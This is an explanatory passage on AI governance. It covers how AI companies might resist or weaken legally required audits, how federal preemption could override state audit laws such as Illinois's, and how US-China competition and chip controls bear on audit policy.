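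A company that rejects the rules can still resist them. It can argue in court that a request goes too far, or give investigators more documents than they can easily review. It can also leave the market, as Meta partly did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty there. A legal duty to be audited doesn't guarantee that the auditor is independent, either. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, as listed companies usually do with their accountants, the auditor still has an incentive to keep the contract.

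Requiring audits by law also moves much of the dispute into lawmaking, where the companies have influence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents them as a minimum and opposes broad preemption. Under preemption, a federal law overrides state laws, so a weak federal law with broad preemption could cancel stronger audit requirements in a state such as Illinois. A company that disliked those audits might then gain more from supporting such a law than from refusing to admit the auditors.

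Opponents of audits can also point to foreign competitors. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and an audit delays each American release by two months. The lead falls to five months, but it does not keep shrinking unless the audits also slow the research behind the next model. Amodei supports chip controls and measures against distillation, partly to keep China from taking the lead during a slowdown. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the slowdown.

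Alberto also reports that Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies." An American law can force OpenAI to open its records even if OpenAI thinks the law is unfair, but it cannot force a developer in Beijing that keeps its models and records in China to do so. Washington would need the Chinese government's agreement to get equivalent audits there, and Beijing could ask for an end to the chip controls in return.
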